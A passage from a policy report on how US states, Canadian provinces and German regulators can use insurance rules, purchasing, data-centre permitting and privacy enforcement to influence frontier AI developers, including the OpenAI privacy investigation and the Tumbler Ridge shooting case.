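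The injured customer never signed that contract and can still sue OpenAI directly. If more businesses lose their cover, more plaintiffs will have reason to sue the developer, because it may be the only defendant able to pay. The exclusions could therefore expose developers to more lawsuits, although no commissioner appears to have approved them for that reason.

### How much cover the developers have

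OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, citing the Financial Times, though another person told the newspaper that the true figure was significantly lower. Even $300 million is small beside recent claims. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors and that its insurance did not pay the whole sum. New Mexico's case against Meta reached $942 million.

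Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A company has legal reasons to list every risk before it sells shares, so the warning is not a forecast. But it matches what Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says about the market.

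Some losses cannot be insured. California law bars insurers from paying penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI itself would have to pay any such penalties in Bonta's suit. Insurers can also dispute claims that look covered. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction suits.

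Dawn reported that OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to create a "captive", an insurance company it would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. States license captives, and some compete to attract them. A captive makes a company set money aside, but unless the captive buys cover from other insurers, the company still pays for its own accidents. The captive's managers also work for the company whose safety they would be checking.

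### Proposals to make cover compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) sets out a version for frontier developers. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, even if it had been careful, up to a legal cap, and would have to insure against that liability. Victims would not have to work out which company was at fault, but they would bear any loss above the cap unless the government paid.

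The nuclear precedent is the federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress. The shared contribution gives each operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A July 2026 report by insurers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched an AI equivalent with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. A single state would struggle to copy this scheme because it depends on reaching every company in the industry.

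States already impose a simpler insurance requirement on drivers. Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But insurers can price drivers' risk much more easily than AI developers' risk, because there are millions of drivers, they crash often, and one crash seldom causes another.

California already applies a similar rule to one kind of AI, driverless cars. A company testing them on the state's roads must show that it can pay $5 million in claims, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. That would cover a serious crash but not a catastrophe, and a frontier developer could easily meet a $5 million requirement. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires developers to carry any insurance.

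Catastrophe bonds, which California's public earthquake insurer has used, could add money from outside the insurance industry. Investors earn interest on the bond, but if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. The money is set aside before the disaster, so victims need not worry that an insurer will fail. For AI, the hard part is defining the disaster. An earthquake's magnitude can be measured, but investors and victims could argue for years about whether a model caused an attack. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

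### What a premium could change

An insurance mandate could ease the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can charge a careful developer less. In the earlier example, now with yearly figures, a $20 million precaution halves a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm.

An insurer starts with the expected loss. If it sells $2 billion of cover, and the accident would use all of it, the expected loss is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. The insurer also has expenses, and it must keep a great deal of money available for a rare payout. Assume that it charges twice the expected loss, $40 million. That is 2 percent of the cover, at the lower end of the 2 to 3 percent that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, assumes as an average for American property and liability insurance. The precaution halves the expected loss and so halves the premium:

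| Compulsory cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

On premium savings alone, the $20 million precaution breaks even at $2 billion of cover and is clearly worthwhile at $10 billion. It falls far short of breaking even at $300 million, the top estimate of OpenAI's cover in 2025. A mandate therefore has to require a large amount of cover to affect decisions about catastrophic risk. But a premium of $200 million a year would ruin a start-up worth $500 million, so a large mandate would also protect the biggest developers from new competitors.

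The calculation depends on the insurer knowing that the chance is 1 percent and seeing that the precaution halves it. No insurer can currently do either with confidence. If an insurer charged every developer the same premium, careful developers would get no discount for their precautions.

### Could insurers do a regulator's job?

Insurers have improved safety before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt its model codes as law. Car insurers have funded crash tests since the mid-20th century. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. It can also revise its conditions at each renewal, faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

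Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers few probing questions about security, and paid ransoms that helped finance further attacks. CSIS replies that those insurers had no reliable way to check what their customers were doing, and proposes licensed organisations that would verify AI systems. Connecticut has authorised up to five of them in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008.

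Trout thinks insurers would help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product fails them. That is plausible, but insurers know least about such catastrophes. Past AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, and none was a mass-casualty event. Insurers cannot examine the most capable models when developers restrict access to them, so the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says they must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

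Insurers can cover a risk that has no record of past losses. In 1957, when there had been hardly any commercial reactors, they offered reactor owners $60 million of cover. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, estimates that the commercial market can provide at most about $20 billion for a single company. However, specialist AI insurers now offer at most about $50 million per customer.

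Correlated losses are a harder problem. Insurance works because most customers do not have accidents in the same year. A fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer that covered many of them would face all their claims together. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This is a stronger argument against covering the model's users than its developer, because a developer's policy can set one limit for the whole event. But a low limit would leave most victims unpaid.

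Large companies can also avoid the insurers that commissioners supervise most closely. When licensed insurers will not cover a risk, a business can turn to the surplus-lines market, where insurers do not need approval for their policy wording or prices. Large buyers can use this market more easily than small ones. A 2010 federal law gives only the buyer's home state authority over such a purchase. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that is California, so New York or Illinois could do little about the terms of their surplus-lines policies. A company can also buy cover offshore, for example in Bermuda.

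A state could close some of these gaps by specifying what counts as compulsory insurance. It might refuse to accept the developer's own funds or a policy from its captive insurer, as Trout recommends, and require the insurer to inspect the developer's testing. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, since competing insurers might lower their standards to win customers. The owners would then pay for each other's accidents, which would give them a reason to insist on strict inspections. But because there are so few developers, they might also agree on lenient ones.

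It is unclear whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act would protect a state requirement that AI developers buy insurance. The Supreme Court asks whether a practice spreads a policyholder's risk, is central to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and is limited to the insurance industry. The requirement fits the last test badly because it regulates companies outside that industry. A federal law blocking state rules on AI development might therefore override it without mentioning insurance. A state rule about what AI insurance policies must contain would be safer from such a law, but a developer could avoid it by not buying a policy.

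## State purchasing rules, and land and power for data centres

A state can also bargain with AI developers, as a customer for their software and as a host for their data centres.

### California's order on buying AI

On 30 March 2026 Governor Newsom signed an order on how California buys AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) describes public purchasing as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". Newsom gave the departments that run state contracting and technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for vendors, a deadline that Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* puts at 28 July. A company seeking a contract would "attest to and explain" its safeguards in three areas:

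- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- models that show harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance and discrimination

Nothing on the list concerns the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses, although the departments could add to it. As under SB 53, the vendor would describe its own policies and the state would set no minimum standard.

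Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest" because the departments only make recommendations. According to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order applies to vendors nationwide but lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to review existing contracts. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) notes that the Trump administration objects to state rules on algorithmic discrimination, so companies that also sell to the federal government could face federal scrutiny for safeguards that satisfy California's bias certification.

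The order also responds to a federal dispute. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude. The label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new label of this kind and, if it was improper, to make sure that agencies could keep buying from the company. The clause may not cover Anthropic, because its label came before the order. California hardly needed the clause, because the label does not bind a state that is spending its own money.

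### What California got from Anthropic

On 29 June, a month before the certifications were due, Newsom announced a deal that lets every state agency, city and county buy Claude at half price. The deal also includes free staff training and technical help, but the announcement lists no commitment about how Anthropic develops or tests its models (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*, stressed that the state went ahead despite the federal label. Maryland had made a similar deal in 2025, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price*.

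California does not appear to have announced any vendor certifications by early December. Newsom's next order on AI safety, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, mentions the March order but no certifications under it. In the new order, he asked for advice on much stronger measures: independent auditors inside the large developers' laboratories, a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. He wanted to change state law to introduce all of these, which suggests that he did not expect purchasing terms to deliver them.

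California could still combine the two approaches. Newsom had just signed a law to certify independent organisations that check AI systems, and the state must publish its criteria for them by May 2027. After that, an agency could refuse to buy a model that no certified organisation had examined.

The deal also leaves two state agencies somewhat dependent on a company they help to supervise. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) reports that the department and the Office of Emergency Services use Claude to find and patch flaws in state software. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives Anthropic's confidential risk summaries and incident reports, and the Department of Technology advises on which developers the law should cover. This dependence need not affect the agencies' judgment,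 but when a state buys from a developer, the developer also gains some influence over the state.

### How much pressure a contract can apply

California has one of the largest state budgets in the country but is still a small customer of frontier AI developers. Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. The California Governor's Office (2026) reports that pooling contracts for all kinds of information technology has helped save $12 million, which is roughly one hour of the two companies' revenue.

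If California bought a subscription for each of 250,000 state workers at a discounted price of $15 a month, it would pay $45 million a year, or 0.045 percent of $100 billion. A company would not redesign its training for that amount. If every state and local government did the same for their combined total of about 20 million employees, they would pay $3.6 billion a year, or 3.6 percent. Losing that much would hurt a company, but the states would have to agree on terms, and California and Texas want different things from an AI vendor.

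The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that even a much bigger buyer than a state can fail to make a developer give way. The Pentagon's contract was worth up to $200 million, and its supply-chain label also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic kept its limits and went to court. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" in August. A month later, Croxton reported, Anthropic lost its legal fight to remove the label, and the company had still not given way.

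Purchasing rules work better for terms that place little burden on the vendor, such as how long it keeps the state's data or whether it trains models on public records. A developer may accept such terms for the publicity of having a government customer.

### Texas as a buyer

Texas has mostly used its buying power to keep out Chinese technology. In January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott banned the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on government-issued devices. A state law passed that year, SB 1964, requires the state's technology department to write an ethics code and minimum standards for the AI systems that agencies use. Neither measure requires American frontier developers to change how they build models. StateScoop reported that Texas and California were the first states to join a $15 million programme in which Anthropic offers governments Claude credits for cyber defence.

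Texas has also tried to use contracts to influence what companies do elsewhere. A 2017 law required state contractors to certify that they did not boycott Israel. Bahia Amawi, a speech therapist in a school district near Austin, lost her contract when she refused to sign. In 2019 a federal judge blocked the law as a violation of the First Amendment, and the legislature then narrowed it to larger companies and contracts.

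### Where a buyer's freedom stops

The dormant Commerce Clause limits how a state regulates, but it does not apply when the state buys or sells like anyone else in a market. The Supreme Court adopted this market-participant rule in 1976, in a case about Maryland's payments for scrapped cars, and relied on it in 1980 to let South Dakota sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first.

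The state's freedom covers only the market it has entered. Alaska once sold timber on condition that the buyer process it in the state, and in 1984 four justices concluded that Alaska was regulating the processing business, in which it took no part. By the same reasoning, California could require safety tests on the model it buys. Requiring the vendor to test models it never sells to the state would look more like regulation, though the dormant Commerce Clause might still permit this if California treated in-state and out-of-state vendors alike.

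Federal statutes set a second limit, and two labour law cases show where it applies. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state's refusal to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years, because Wisconsin was punishing past conduct rather than getting better value. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour required its contractors to accept a union agreement that ruled out strikes for ten years. The Court unanimously allowed this, since a private owner with a large project might want the same protection from delay.

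A term in one contract, tied to the work the state is paying for, therefore has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, but a blacklist is riskier. California's March order calls for recommendations on refusing contracts to companies that a court has found to have undermined privacy or civil liberties. This resembles Wisconsin's rule, but federal civil-rights law generally leaves states a good deal of room to add penalties, whereas federal labour law leaves almost none. If Congress passed a broad statute on AI, a blacklist of developers would become more vulnerable unless the statute exempted state purchasing, as the White House has proposed.

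Federal foreign policy can also override a state's purchasing rules. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders doing business in Burma, because Congress had imposed its own sanctions. Texas's DeepSeek ban looks less vulnerable to such a challenge, since it protects the state's own devices and does not try to change China's behaviour.

The First Amendment limits a state when it buys as well as when it regulates, as Amawi's case showed. A state cannot cancel a developer's contract because its chief executive criticised the governor. But it can probably require a safety test, because that requirement concerns the product.

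### Pension funds as shareholders

States also own parts of these companies through their public employees' pension funds. The largest, the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), manages more than $500 billion and holds shares in most large American companies, including Alphabet and Meta.

Owning shares gives public pension funds little control over AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. California's constitution also requires pension trustees to act for the fund's members, so the governor cannot order CalPERS to vote for a safety proposal. The trustees would need a financial reason to support one, such as the cost of lawsuits after an accident.

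A state pension fund may have more use for its right to sue. A shareholder needs $2 million of Anthropic stock to sue over how the company balances profit and public purpose, which few members of the public own but a state fund easily could. A fund could not bring this kind of suit against SpaceX, which has no duty to strike such a balance. Texas law also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its stock before they can sue on its behalf.

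### What a data centre needs from a state

A frontier developer can write software anywhere, but it has to train models in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. To open one, the builder needs several decisions, and different bodies make them:

1. A county or city decides under its zoning rules whether the land can hold an industrial building of that size.
2. A state environmental agency issues permits for the backup generators' exhaust and, in many states, for drawing or discharging large amounts of cooling water.
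3. The local utility and the regional grid operator study whether power plants and lines can carry the extra load. Projects wait in a queue, often for years.
4. A state utility commission approves the tariff, meaning the price and terms on which the utility sells the power.
5. The legislature decides whether the servers are free of sales tax, as they are in more than 30 states.

The electricity tariff for data centres matters most to a utility's other customers. If the utility builds a power plant for a data centre that never opens, or that closes after five years, households pay for it through their bills. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators addressed this by requiring new data centres above 25 megawatts (MW) in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Requests for connection then fell from about 30 gigawatts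 (GW, or 1,000 MW) to 13 GW. Many of the earlier requests were probably speculative, from builders who had applied in several places at once.

### New York pauses

In May 2026 New York Governor Hochul told reporters that she was not considering an outright pause on large data centres. In June the legislature passed a bill that would pause them for a year and that also included measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Hochul imposed her own pause by executive order on 14 July, and by October she had made it central to her re-election campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). Her order is narrower than the bill (DLA Piper, 2026, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*), which was still awaiting her decision on 2 September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers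 top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

New York's order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre that can use 50 MW or more, about as much as 40,000 homes. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete and those mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research. Local permits continue as before, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no end date, although news reports such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave the length as up to a year.

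DLA Piper reports that nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests were waiting for a grid connection in May, more than a third of New York's peak demand. Hochul counted 30 pending applications. Bisnow valued the halted development at $10 billion (*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026). In November 2025, Anthropic had chosen New York and Texas for the first sites in a $50 billion building programme, so the moratorium could affect a frontier developer if those plans need new permits.

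New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Maine's legislature approved one earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restricting data centres, but counties and towns have enacted most of the restrictions in force (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Legislators nationwide have filed more than 300 bills on data centres (Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*).

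### Louisiana builds

In 2024 Louisiana's legislature exempted data-centre equipment from state and local sales tax for 20 years if the builder invested at least $200 million and created 50 jobs. That December Meta announced a $10 billion data centre with about 500 permanent jobs in Richland Parish, a poor farming area in the north-east of the state. Meta first planned more than 2 GW of computing there, and Zuckerberg has said that the site could grow to 5 GW.

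The local utility, Entergy, asked to build three gas plants for Meta's data centre in Louisiana, with a combined capacity of 2.26 GW and a cost of about $3.2 billion. The state's Public Service Commission approved them in August 2025 by four votes to one. Meta agreed to cover most of the plants' cost, but its contract lasts 15 years and gas plants usually run for at least 30. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, Entergy's other customers could have to pay the remaining cost.

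The tax break is also large. If half of the first $10 billion went on servers and other equipment, a combined sales tax of about 10 percent would have raised $500 million, or $1 million for each permanent job. The loss recurs whenever Meta replaces its chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years. In return, Louisiana got construction work, jobs and investment in a region that had little. It asked for nothing on the safety of the models that Meta will train there.

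### Can a site permit carry safety conditions?

An official deciding on a permit has to follow the law that created it. A water agency can refuse a data centre that would drain an aquifer, but no water statute lets it refuse because the tenant's models might help someone make a weapon. The Constitution adds a similar limit. In Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987) and Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a government demands land in exchange for a building permit, the demand must relate to the harm the building would do and be roughly proportionate to it. Later cases extended this rule to demands for money. A fee for grid upgrades would easily pass the test, but a fee for AI safety research probably would not.

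The company that holds a data centre's permits is often not the AI developer. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe constructed the buildings and Oracle rents them to supply OpenAI with computing. A permit condition on Crusoe would reach OpenAI only if Crusoe's contract with Oracle and Oracle's contract with OpenAI both included it.

Tax exemptions are a better place for safety terms, because no company has a right to one and a legislature can set the conditions. Louisiana already requires investment and jobs in return for its exemption. It could also require anyone training a frontier model in an exempt building to hire an outside evaluator. The legislature would be acting as a government, not as a buyer, so the market-participant rule would not protect the requirement, but the state would not need that protection if the terms were the same for local and out-of-state companies. No state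 appears to have tried this, probably because states compete with their neighbours on tax breaks and each extra condition makes an offer less attractive.

Electricity records could also help with safety as evidence. With Nvidia's H100 chip, common in 2023 and 2024, a training run of 10^26 operations takes very roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. A data centre at New York's 50 MW threshold would use that much in about 12 weeks, and newer chips need less. A utility commission therefore knows which sites are big enough for frontier training. It could not tell training from answering users' questions, but regulators who now rely on what developers choose to disclose would know which sites to ask about.

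### Moving the computing elsewhere

A developer can train a model in one state and sell it in all fifty, since users do not notice where the chips are. If the developer turns down a state before construction starts, it loses little beyond the time spent on the application. So a state that was alone in demanding safety terms would probably lose the project to another state or to a foreign country such as the United Arab Emirates, which is building a large site with OpenAI.

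A state gains bargaining power over developers as electricity gets scarcer. OpenAI reported about 1.9 GW of computing and more than $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, or around $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a year's delay to a 50 MW project would cost about $500 million in revenue, 500 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The developer loses this revenue only if it cannot find power elsewhere, which is hard when grid connections take years. The state also gains influence once the data centre is built, because the company cannot move a $10 billion facility. But by then the company has its permits and a long power contract, so the state has few decisions left to make until the company wants to expand.

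Developers have other ways around a reluctant state. xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after environmental groups complained that it was running far more without one. The federal Energy Department has offered developers sites on its own land, where local zoning has little force. In October 2025 it also asked the federal energy regulator to take charge of connecting very large users to high-voltage lines, which would give the federal government part of a decision that states now influence.

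## Canadian provinces and other subnational regulators abroad

Canadian provinces are not bound by the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause, and Canada's federal government has less power to override provincial laws than Congress has to override state laws. But no province has a leading frontier developer. Canada's best-known model maker, Cohere of Toronto, is much smaller than the leading American developers.

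### How Canada divides power

Canada's 1867 constitution gives the provinces authority over "property and civil rights". Here "civil rights" means private legal relations, such as contracts and injury claims, not protection from discrimination. Provinces therefore control most of consumer law, insurance and injury law, and much of the law on how businesses use personal information. Parliament controls criminal law and "trade and commerce", but Canadian courts read the trade power more narrowly than American courts read Congress's commerce power. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected a federal plan for a national securities regulator because day-to-day regulation of an industry belongs to the provinces. A federal law forbidding provinces to regulate AI would probably face the same objection.

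The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, subject to "reasonable limits", but a legislature can override that protection for five years at a time. Québec has done this for laws on religious dress and the French language. If a Canadian court held that an AI disclosure law violated free expression, a province could still keep the law in force, which no US state could do.

### The joint investigation of OpenAI

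In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later the commissioner replaced that case with a broader joint investigation with the privacy offices of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta, the three provinces with their own general privacy laws for business. Staff from the four offices interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and spent six months testing ChatGPT in a laboratory. The offices published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026).

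OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no offices or staff in the country. The Canadian regulators applied a test that requires a "real and substantial connection" to the place whose law applies. They found one because OpenAI had trained its models partly on information about Canadians, and that training was inseparable from the service it later sold them. Coverage under California's AB 2013, by contrast, depends on whether Californians can use the product.

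OpenAI also argued that the federal and British Columbian commissioners could not both have jurisdiction. The commissioners replied that Canadian courts expect federal and provincial privacy laws to work together. British Columbia's Court of Appeal had recently confirmed the province's jurisdiction in an earlier joint investigation of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, called it disappointing that large American companies keep raising such challenges.

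### Did OpenAI need consent to train on public web pages?

The four offices examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none accepted that OpenAI had met the consent rules when it trained those models on personal information copied from public websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* notes that this information could include people's health conditions and political views, and details about children.

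The offices disagreed about whether OpenAI could fix the problem. In reply to their preliminary findings, the company described a new tool that detects and masks private individuals' names, phone numbers and other identifying details in training data. The federal commissioner decided that, with this tool and other safeguards, OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, partly because people now know more about how companies train AI. Scassa thinks this stretches the idea of consent to the point of "fantasy", because Parliament has not updated the law.

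The British Columbia and Alberta statutes have stricter wording. Without express consent, a person must at least have voluntarily given the organisation the information for the purpose in question, or have received notice and a chance to refuse. Someone who described an illness on a web forum in 2015 did not give that information to OpenAI and got no notice from it. Masking the person's name reduces the harm but does not create consent. The two provincial offices concluded that OpenAI had no valid consent for the data it scraped and could not obtain consent. They declined to rule on newer models, but their reasoning would seem to make it unlawful in both provinces to train any model the way OpenAI trained GPT-4.

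In Québec, OpenAI relied on an exemption for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The province's privacy commission accepted that the exemption might cover some licensed news archives, but not ChatGPT's training as a whole. It reasoned that a model that predicts likely words does not exercise a journalist's editorial judgment. The commission also recommended that OpenAI stop training on users' chats unless they opt in.

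### What each commissioner can order

| Office | Binding orders? | Largest fine for a company | Finding, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | No, but can go to court | C$100,000, for a few offences | Conditionally resolved |
| Québec | Yes | C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Consent and retention of data unresolved |
| British Columbia | Yes | C$100,000 | Unresolved |
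| Alberta | Yes | C$100,000 | Unresolved |

Québec's fines come from a 2021 reform known as Law 25. The commission can itself impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue. It has to prosecute the company in court to seek the 4 percent maximum, which doubles for a repeat offence. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 4 percent is $2 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation and New York's RAISE Act at most $3 million. An American consumer-protection penalty could match Québec's only if a court counted each account as a separate violation.

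OpenAI trained both models before Québec's new penalties took effect in September 2023, so a fine would have to be based on what it has done since then, such as keeping the data. The commission does not appear to have fined the company by early December 2026. It has said it will consider how OpenAI responds to its recommendations before deciding whether to issue orders.

### What OpenAI changed

None of the three provinces ordered OpenAI to do anything in the May report, although all of them could have. The offices had recommended that it stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. They had also asked it to remove what its existing models had learned from Canadians' data without consent, or to show why it could not. OpenAI disputed their findings and agreed to much less. It promised clearer notices about training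 on chats, more readable data exports, tighter control of old datasets, and quarterly progress reports. The last deadlines passed on 6 November. The online newsroom of BC's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner lists no release from later that month on whether OpenAI had met them.

The masking tool matters more than these promises. OpenAI told the offices that it had used the tool throughout the development of its current models. Because OpenAI sells much the same models everywhere, the investigation may have helped change the training data behind ChatGPT for users worldwide. No US state is known to have changed what a frontier developer trains on. However, European regulators had raised similar concerns, and the offices relied on OpenAI's own evaluations for evidence that the tool works.

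The provinces may have avoided issuing orders because the orders would probably have ended up in court. In 2021 all three ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents' faces, and the company was still appealing when the OpenAI findings came out. Those cases could also weaken the provinces' laws. In 2025 an Alberta judge struck out part of the province's rule on publicly available information because it conflicted with freedom of expression.

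The investigation took three years, and OpenAI had retired both models by the time it ended. A regulator this slow can influence how a company trains its next model but can hardly stop a release.

### British Columbia after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over worrying conversations but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

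The federal government reacted first, summoning OpenAI's safety officials to explain why they had not alerted anyone, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026). OpenAI then told federal ministers that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and would set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. In the spring Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry". Canadian privacy law had allowed, but not required, the company to warn the police about a threat to life. That gap remains, since OpenAI changed its policy voluntarily and can reverse it.

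British Columbia's privacy commissioner then used provincial powers to open an investigation and order OpenAI to produce documents. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's orders are binding, but a company can delay compliance by challenging them.

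The province also sued OpenAI for negligence on 21 September, in a federal court in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that managers refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its complaint (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If the province wins, the money will go to the town, partly for a new school. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said she chose California because OpenAI made the decision there.

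OpenAI wants the victims' similar suits moved to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the relevant police, doctors and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. The argument is reasonable, although OpenAI argued during the privacy investigation that Canadian authorities had no jurisdiction over much of its conduct. OpenAI would probably also face smaller awards in Canada, where courts cap damages for pain and suffering at an inflation-indexed amount, now roughly C$470,000.

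OpenAI had refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat logs. In the California suits, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 3 December, except for passages such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason for secrecy, but Corley noted that the province opposed sealing the logs and that nobody there had claimed a privacy interest. The documents are due to be released on 8 December.

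### German states and the DeepSeek app

Germany's *Länder* have their own data-protection authorities, but they mostly enforce the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. In May 2025 Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, told the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required both companies to review her report but not to remove the app, and they do not appear to have removed it.

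Kamp could act because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. When a company has one, the GDPR gives the lead role to the regulator in the country of its main European office, which is Ireland for OpenAI and Meta. A German state therefore has less power over the American developers than over DeepSeek, but it can still take emergency measures for up to three months. Hamburg's authority considered using them against Meta's plan to train AI on public posts in 2025, but dropped the idea after a court in Cologne refused to block the plan.

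### Chinese provinces and the central register

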